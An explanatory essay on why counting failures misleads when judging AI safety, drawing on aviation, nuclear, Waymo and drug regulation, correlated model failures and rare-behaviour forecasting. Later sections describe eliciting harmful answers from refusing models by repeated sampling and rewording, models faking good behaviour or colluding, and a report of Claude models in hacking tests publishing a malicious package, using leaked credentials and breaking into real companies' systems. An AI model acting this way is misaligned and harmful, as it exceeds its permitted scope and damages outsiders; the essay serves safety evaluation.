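Aviation deals with systematic faults by controlling how developers write and check software. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the main standard, DO-178C, as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. Developers assign each piece of software a level based on the worst effect a malfunction could have, from A for a catastrophe to E for no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D 26 and level E none. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

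Engineers can't convert a software level in the standard into a failure rate. Catastrophic hardware failures must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and safety engineers calculate whether the parts meet that limit, but they don't include a failure rate for the software. Leaving it out is more honest than inventing one, but it means nobody can say how much safer level A software is than level B. Following the standard also doesn't catch a bad design that programmers implement faithfully, as happened with the 737 MAX.

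Under a 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a company that wants a digital protection system to assume that a software error disables all the redundant channels at once, and to analyse each accident the plant is designed for on that assumption. If the error could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function or an equivalent one, and this backup must be unlikely to fail from the same cause. In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy so that companies can use risk analysis to justify other protections in some cases.

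Of the two approaches, the NRC's is easier to transfer to AI. DO-178C depends on tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out, and an AI model has no lines of code that correspond to "don't delete files without asking". Under the NRC's approach, a developer can suppose that every copy has a particular fault and work out what would stop it from doing serious harm, without knowing how likely the fault is. A second copy of the model is a poor check on the first because it has the same weights. A model from another company or a simple program with fixed limits should do better, though programs written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs.

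### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the same driving software across its fleet and reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its recent recalls have been for faults in that software.

In August 2025, a software update changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, cars waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing on the defect, lists 3,067 affected vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. In a carmaker's recall over a batch of bad welds, that share may be a few percent.

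Counting helped Waymo's engineers find the school bus fault in October, while looking into a rise in the rate at which Waymo cars were passing the buses. Waymo sent a correction to every affected vehicle between November 5 and 17. In an ordinary recall, by contrast, owners have to bring their cars to a garage, and many never do.

Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned freeway construction zones. On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a work zone, and five more did much the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars recognise closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on June 8. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers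 3,871 vehicles, all with the defect. The software sometimes failed to recognise the work zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

The filing lists thirteen entries and mentions others. Twelve of the thirteen happened on two days, which would be very unlikely if the cars failed independently. Presumably several cars met the same kind of closure on the same day. The four weeks between the two clusters would have reassured anyone watching a monthly average, but they were quiet partly because Waymo had kept cars off some freeways.

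By June 29, every car capable of driving without a human had the new software. But between October 1 and November 6, eight more incidents involved closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three cars drove into freeway lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. The new recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

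Waymo had also filed a recall in May because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A second recall, in November, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. NHTSA is also investigating whether the school-bus fix worked, and most of the violations at issue came after Waymo had installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

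Over the same period, Waymo has reported that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in his report on the recalls. The recalls don't refute this, because almost all of the driving that goes into the average takes place where there are no cones across the lane. The eleven entries in October and November also involved no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to the crash rate.

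Suppose a car meets a confusing closure on one freeway trip in 10,000 and drives into half of these closures. The fault would then affect one trip in 20,000, and only a small fraction of those would end in a crash. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a human driver should care mainly about the overall crash rate, but for a road worker standing behind the cones, what matters is the one-in-two chance that a car meeting the closure drives into it. California's regulator imposed its ban because cars had repeatedly entered active work zones, and it did not wait for the crash rate to change.

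An advantage of a shared design is that Waymo can send one correction to every car in days. AI developers can update even faster when they run the model on their own servers, though they can't recall copies of a model whose weights anyone may download. But a new release put the school-bus fault into Waymo's whole fleet, and after the June correction every car could still drive into a closed lane. A correction that changes the weights or software every unit runs should get some of the scrutiny that the original version received.

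### Why rates work for medicines

All units of a mass-produced product share its design faults, and regulators count failures of those products anyway. For example, every tablet of a drug contains the same compound, so if the compound can damage the liver, every tablet can. The FDA still gets useful information from the rate of liver damage.

A drug can have a meaningful rate of harm even when every tablet is the same, because the patients vary. They differ in their genes, age, other illnesses and other drugs, and whether a tablet does harm depends on that combination. Doctors prescribe the drug to a large and fairly stable mix of people, without choosing the ones it will hurt. The next million patients will resemble the last million, so a reaction that struck 1 in 20,000 will probably strike about 1 in 20,000 again.

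A drug's measured rate of harm can stop being a good guide when the mix of patients changes. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine causes a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction in 1 to 6 of every 10,000 new users in mostly white populations. In some Asian countries the risk is about ten times higher, largely because one gene variant is more common there. In 2007 the FDA recommended that doctors test patients from populations where the variant is common before prescribing the drug.

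Failure rates are even less useful when someone sets out to cause harm. In 1982 someone who was never caught put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Until then anyone could open a bottle, change its contents and put it back on the shelf, and the good safety record of millions of bottles had depended on nobody doing this. The maker recalled about 31 million bottles, and within weeks the FDA required packaging that would show signs of tampering.

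Regulators can treat many of an AI model's everyday errors much like a drug's side effects. If a chatbot gets 2% of tax questions wrong for a large and steady group of users, it will probably get about 2% wrong next month, and a regulator could reasonably set a threshold on that rate. The comparison fails when people use the model for something new or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Patients can't rewrite their genes to provoke a side effect, but anyone with an account can try a thousand versions of a question, and a version that works on one copy of the model will work about as often on every other copy.

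## How much evidence many copies of one model provide

Before deploying a new model, a developer can run a million test sessions in a few days. If none of them ends in a serious failure, that is a good sign, but the developer still needs to know how common serious failures could be without appearing in the tests.

If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

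(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model has run n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A million clean sessions therefore put the limit at 3 in a million. The FAA's figure of 0.693 for parts that have never failed comes from the same calculation with 50% in place of 5%. It gives a central estimate of the rate, which is less than a quarter of the 95% limit.

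A limit of 3 serious failures per million sessions would still allow 300 a day in a product with 100 million daily sessions. The limit assumes that the testers notice every failure. People can't read a million transcripts, so another AI model usually has to grade them, and if it misses half of the failures, the limit doubles.

### Why testers could not prove that software was safe enough

Engineers who tried this with aircraft software could not run the tests for long enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that limit, one computer would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a failure-free record long enough for the 3/n rule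 would take three times as long. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

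A fix can also add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except by running the software for a long time again. This is a bigger problem for AI models, because retraining a model to remove one fault changes weights that affect much of what it does.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight software handles ten inputs a second or more.

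The developer of an AI model can run thousands of copies at once, and may only want to show that a failure happens in fewer than one session in a million. Three million sessions without that failure would be enough, if the sessions were independent.

### A million sessions in a thousand kinds of situation

Test sessions usually come in groups. A developer might write 1,000 scenarios, such as a customer asking for a refund or an agent cleaning up a database, and run each one 1,000 times with small changes. Sessions from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

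Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview whole households, because members of one family give similar answers. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that the correlated ones are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of sessions, m is the number of each kind, and r is the correlation between failures in two sessions of the same kind. When r = 0, one session's failure doesn't help predict whether another will fail, and when r = 1, either all sessions of a kind fail or none do.

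With a million clean sessions in 1,000 kinds of situation, m is 1,000 and the results are as follows.

| Correlation (r) | Independent sessions they are worth | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 0.01 | about 91,000 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 9,900 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | about 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

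Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the limit a hundredfold. Suppose the model fails in one session in ten in a few bad kinds of situation and never fails in the others, which makes r about 0.1. A thousand sessions of a bad kind would almost certainly include a failure, so with a clean record we can be almost certain that none of the 1,000 kinds tested is bad. But by the 3/n rule, up to 3 in 1,000 of all the kinds the model will meet could still be bad. The model fails in one session in ten of those, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

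More sessions of the same kinds add almost no evidence. Ten million sessions in these 1,000 kinds would still be equivalent to only about 10,000 independent ones. Spreading the original million over 10,000 kinds would make them equivalent to about 92,000 without any more computing, though someone would have to devise 9,000 more scenarios.

Nobody can estimate r from data with no failures, because the correlation shows up in how failures bunch, with many in a few kinds of situation and none in the rest. A clean record fits r = 0 and r = 1 equally well. The developer could use an estimate from an older version that did fail, or from milder failures of the same version, but serious failures may bunch more tightly than mild ones. The cautious choice is r = 1, which means counting kinds of situation and ignoring the number of sessions. In the example, that raises the developer's original limit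 a thousandfold, to 3 in 1,000.

Counting the kinds of situation tested also takes judgement. Testers have to decide whether a refund request in French is the same kind of situation as one in English, and the model's faults may not match their categories. The 1,000 kinds also have to be a fair sample of what users will do. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. If the model can recognise a test, all million sessions may in effect be of one kind.

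### What varies between copies

Copies of a model differ only in their inputs and in the random choice of words, and each source of variation gives a different kind of evidence.

Suppose the developer sends the same question to 10,000 copies and gets no bad answers. The random draws are independent, so the 3/n rule applies without correction and puts an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of bad answers to that question. The developer has learned almost nothing about how the model would answer if one word of the question were changed. If the developer instead takes 10,000 questions at random from real use and asks each one once, the same limit applies to the average rate over all users, but the model might still answer a particular question badly every time.

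Both tests use copies that share one set of weights, so running more copies doesn't test any other weights, including the next version's. A developer that retrains the model has to start the count again or explain why the old sessions still apply. Some probably do, since a new version usually keeps much of the old one's behaviour, but the 3/n rule can't be used to work out how many.

A developer can get evidence about other weights by using other models. If three models from different companies rarely made the same mistake, the developer could have them check one another and multiply their failure rates. Software engineers in the 1970s hoped to do the same with programs.

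### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

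Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted version.

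Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs on which at least two programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder for everybody.

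Carefully built programs might fail independently even if students' programs don't. Experiments can show that unreliable programs fail together, but no feasible test could show that very reliable ones fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran them for a year would most likely see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low.

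Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that several versions can be expected to do somewhat better than one.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent products and asked each model for one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

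On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. These pooled figures understate how dependent the failures were, because one program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues found 419 joint failures, against about 3 expected under independence.

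Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs written by different companies' agents, in different languages, made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

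Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

That program accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, so voting mainly protected the groups from one program with unusual faults. This helps a buyer who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one, but far less than voting would help if the programs failed independently. Voting did much less about the shared mistake, because in nearly a third of the groups at least two of the three members failed on the same inputs and outvoted the third.

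### Shared mistakes across language models

A single specification might contain one unusually tricky piece of geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) instead had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and simulated majority votes among them.

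A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved only 24% of the possible gain. This is the best direct evidence here of how much a second model adds over a second copy. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, so the extra programs helped least on the inputs where they would have been most useful.

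The gain from voting depended heavily on which models were combined. The pair with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in votes of five. But no combination beat the best model, GPT-OSS, which was right on 98% of problems on its own. Its strongest pairing reached 97%. A developer that already has the best model could lose accuracy by letting weaker ones outvote it.

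These were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may behave differently. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models fail in more similar ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their group had more distinctive failures. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), however, a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. The findings may differ because of the tasks or the models compared.

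In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will make the same mistakes. They asked 38 models the same open-ended questions and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair's answers shared. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of benchmark questions and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, where 0 means no more often than chance.

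The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved the shared mistakes, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain. A simpler measure of difference, based on the meaning of the answers, did not distinguish between the pairs at all.

### Layers of protection that fail together

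Developers usually combine different protections and seldom rely on a vote between models. For example, they may train the model to refuse, have a second model check its output, and limit what the surrounding software can do. As with a reactor's spare pumps, the extra layers help much less if one cause can defeat several of them.

Ghanem gives the general formula for a model that writes code and a checker that reviews it. Let b be the chance that the writer puts in a flaw on a given task and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. The share of tasks on which a flaw gets through is

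average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the writer and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks, the writer makes a mistake 10% of the time and the checker misses half of the mistakes. On easy tasks, the writer makes no mistakes, and the checker would miss 5% of any it was shown. If we multiply the average rates, we get a mistake getting through on about 1 task in 1,000, but the true rate is 1 in 200.

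Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence from the writer directly, by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If the two rates are equal, the checker is effectively independent. The same test would suit a model that grades safety transcripts. Because the test needs flaws, it gets harder as failures get rarer, like every other method here, but people can plant flaws without waiting for a real failure.

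A contract with a different company doesn't guarantee independence, because both companies may license the same model or train on the same public code. Ghanem expects more from tools that work differently, such as mathematical proofs and programs that check code against fixed rules, which can restore independence for the types of flaw they cover. A rule that an agent may never delete a backup doesn't depend on any model's judgement, but it doesn't help against harms that nobody wrote a rule for. Ghanem's article is an argument without new experiments, and its claim that AI writers, defenders and testers fail together is a hypothesis.

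Alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, may share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. They reasoned through each case without taking measurements, and they call the result exploratory.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, and their ways of failing overlap the most. In one, people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. In another, an AI model does the rating according to written rules. In the third, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail if a model learned early in its development to fake good behaviour, if its good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations, or if judging an answer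 were about as hard as producing it. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

Dung and Mai found debate and representation engineering to be a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. In representation engineering, researchers locate patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjust them. Faking could defeat these adjustments, but collusion between models, which could ruin a debate, would not affect them. Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate, so whether the two techniques work together is an open question. Both also depend on training carrying over to new situations as intended, a weakness shared by all seven techniques except a proposed system that would answer questions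 without pursuing goals.

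## Elicited failure, where the input decides

A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone sends the same request again, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will keep refusing. To find out how often the model would comply, a tester has to send the request thousands of times and count the bad answers.

The share of bad answers to a repeated request estimates its elicitation probability, the probability that the input produces the unwanted behaviour when the software samples an answer. Tests that look at one answer per request can miss small elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help with 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, but with 74% at least once when they sampled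 10,000 answers to each. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single answers but reached only 64% with repeated sampling, so the usual single-answer test missed a difference in safety between the two models.

### One in a million

Tiny elicitation probabilities matter because popular products get so many queries. Suppose each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

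1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%, with n = 1,000,000

Angell and colleagues write that a product with a million such queries a day would produce one harmful answer a day. That is right as an average, but about 37% of days will bring none and some will bring two or three. After three million queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer reaches 95%. The 3/n rule rests on the same calculation: if n queries produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

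In practice queries differ enormously in how likely they are to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore use separate measures for the worst query, for the number of bad queries, and for the total. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n queries, the measures are:

- Worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ
- Behaviour frequency = the share of queries with p above a chosen level τ
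- Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Imagine two models that each receive a million different queries. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. Model B fails 63% of the time on one particular query and never on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency, with τ at 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
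| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| Failures expected if 10,000 people send the worst query | 0.01 | 6,300 |

Someone counting failures would see few or none from either model and could not tell the models apart. But model B becomes dangerous as soon as people learn which query makes it fail. It is also easier to repair, because the developer can look for that query and block it, whereas no particular query causes model A's failures.

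### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can test thousands of queries before release, but users may send billions. The worst query among billions will almost certainly be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the worst query gets worse at a fairly predictable pace as the number of queries grows, so a developer can forecast it:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
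2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line through the ten points: log S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

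The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of river records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, regardless of how the other values are distributed. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is nearly straight when plotted this way.

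Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the line holds, it will shrink by a quarter of its remaining size with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
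| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 18 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would most likely see no failure. According to the forecast, though, a million queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in 18 tries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

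Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written requests for each substance. They treated a small part of the requests as the test and a much larger part as the deployment, then compared the forecast from the first with the risk in the second. With 900 test requests and 90,000 deployment requests, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

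That is good for a method that sees 1% of the queries, but with a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 1 in 100 could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Over all the test sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The remaining forecasts therefore seem to have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. The errors lean towards caution, since the method underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

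Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be read directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Real misuse could succeed with thousands of different sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a business writes for its assistant, to see whether any would make a model choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The method worked there too, but those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it would do.

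The procedure assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past use or a small trial release. This seems reasonable for a chatbot whose users ask much the same things from month to month, but such a test doesn't cover a new kind of customer or a tool that lets people use the model in a new way. They also never forecast for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and a product with a billion queries a day would need a much longer extrapolation from the same ten points.

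A developer could also run the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and estimating how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would give a developer grounds for a review before any user had seen a harmful answer.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The first step of the forecast takes the most computation, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force requires tens of thousands of answers to each query. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling from a version of the model that they have made less safe. They use activation steering, which adds to the model's internal signals a pattern that makes harmful answers more likely.

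Researchers then correct for having altered the model, using a method called importance sampling. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on a commercial model. The altered model also has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, or the estimate will miss some of them.

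Angell and colleagues also found that innocently rewording a query can shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so the probability measured for one wording is a poor guide to another. They could still predict the average and worst risk for untested queries by applying extreme value theory to a whole set of measured ones. But if accidental rewording can raise the risk a hundredfold, someone who rewords on purpose can keep only the versions that raise it.

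### When someone is searching for the input

An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal is sampling from a distribution that shifts with every answer. A forecast for a million typical queries is therefore a poor guide to that attacker's thousandth query. Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, and left adaptive ones for later work.

Someone can sometimes elicit a failure just by repeating a request. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success, and a program can send that many in an afternoon. A developer can limit this from outside the model by noticing the repetition and suspending the account.

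Failure counts are especially misleading when people share inputs that make the model fail. Suppose ordinary users hit on such an input by accident once in 10 million sessions, in a product with 100 million sessions a day. The developer sees ten failures a day. Then somebody posts the input online, and 50,000 people try it over a weekend. The developer blocks that wording on Monday, and by Tuesday the count is below ten. The model's weights haven't changed during any of this, and Tuesday's low count doesn't show whether a reworded version would get through.

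Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that passed fixed tests. A pass on a fixed test puts an upper limit on the failure rate for users whose inputs resemble those in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

### The same argument about terrorism

Risk analysts had this dispute in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism with methods from reactor safety, which break an accident into a chain of events and assign each a probability. In 2008 a National Academies committee advised the department not to base decisions on its method until it had corrected several faults, one of which was that the method treated the terrorists' choices as chance events.

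Brown and Cox took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Terrorists gather information and compare options before they act, and some of what they learn is unknown to the defender. The defender's experts may therefore give the wrong probabilities even if they are unbiased and well calibrated. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that hold up reasonably well whatever the attackers know.

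An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose experts judge that 90% of people trying to misuse a model will use method A and 10% will use method B, and the developer can block only one. Blocking A appears to remove 90% of the risk, but if B works as well and takes no more effort, attackers will switch to it within days and the block will have achieved almost nothing. If B takes a month of skilled work and A took an hour, most attackers will give up. An estimate of how much effort each method takes would help the developer tell these cases apart, whereas the experts' 90% doesn't.

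In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach against critics of the department's method. They argued that no single method was likely to be good enough for terrorism and that probabilistic analysis could be useful alongside others. There is a practical case for that view, because a defender has to divide a limited budget, and any division implies a guess about where attacks will come from. Attackers also have limited skill and patience, and many copy what worked for someone else. For AI misuse, a developer can probably use its logs to predict the copiers quite well, but would predict the few inventive attackers badly.

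The disagreement is mostly about the probability that someone will attack in a particular way. A tester can measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, without knowing who will try or when. This is a conditional rate, meaning how often a failure occurs once its triggering conditions are present:

overall rate = share of uses in which the conditions are present × conditional rate

The formula leaves out failures that happen without the conditions. The first factor depends on how people use the model, so it can change overnight. The second depends on the model and its safeguards, so it changes only when they change or when someone finds a better version of the attack.

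### Four cyber tests with an open internet connection

A situation can also elicit failures without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data, an exercise known as capture the flag. One outside partner built all the exercises. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's products, which is normal for such tests. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

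Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

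A test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine, reached the internet, which it took to be a sealed replica, and broke into someone else's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then got into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

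### Seven in 481 million, or four in five

Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records. Its first report, quoted in Willison (2026), counted six among 141,006 test runs. That search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also built a replica of the situation, in which the only solution to the exercise lies outside the permitted systems, on an internet simulated by an AI model. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious code, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. Of 150 runs with Mythos 5, 82% were severely harmful.

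| What counts as exposure | Runs with a serious incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the transcripts in the wide search | 7 of 481 million | about 1.5 in 100 million |
| Transcripts that the first stage of that search flagged | 7 of 9.2 million | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Test runs in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in the replica | 123 of 150 | 82% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 50 million. Hardly any of the 481 million transcripts contained the triggering conditions. The transcripts included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of AI agents helping other agents. The first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, passed only about 2% of them on for review. Another 481 million transcripts of the same kind would halve the overall rate without making any model safer.

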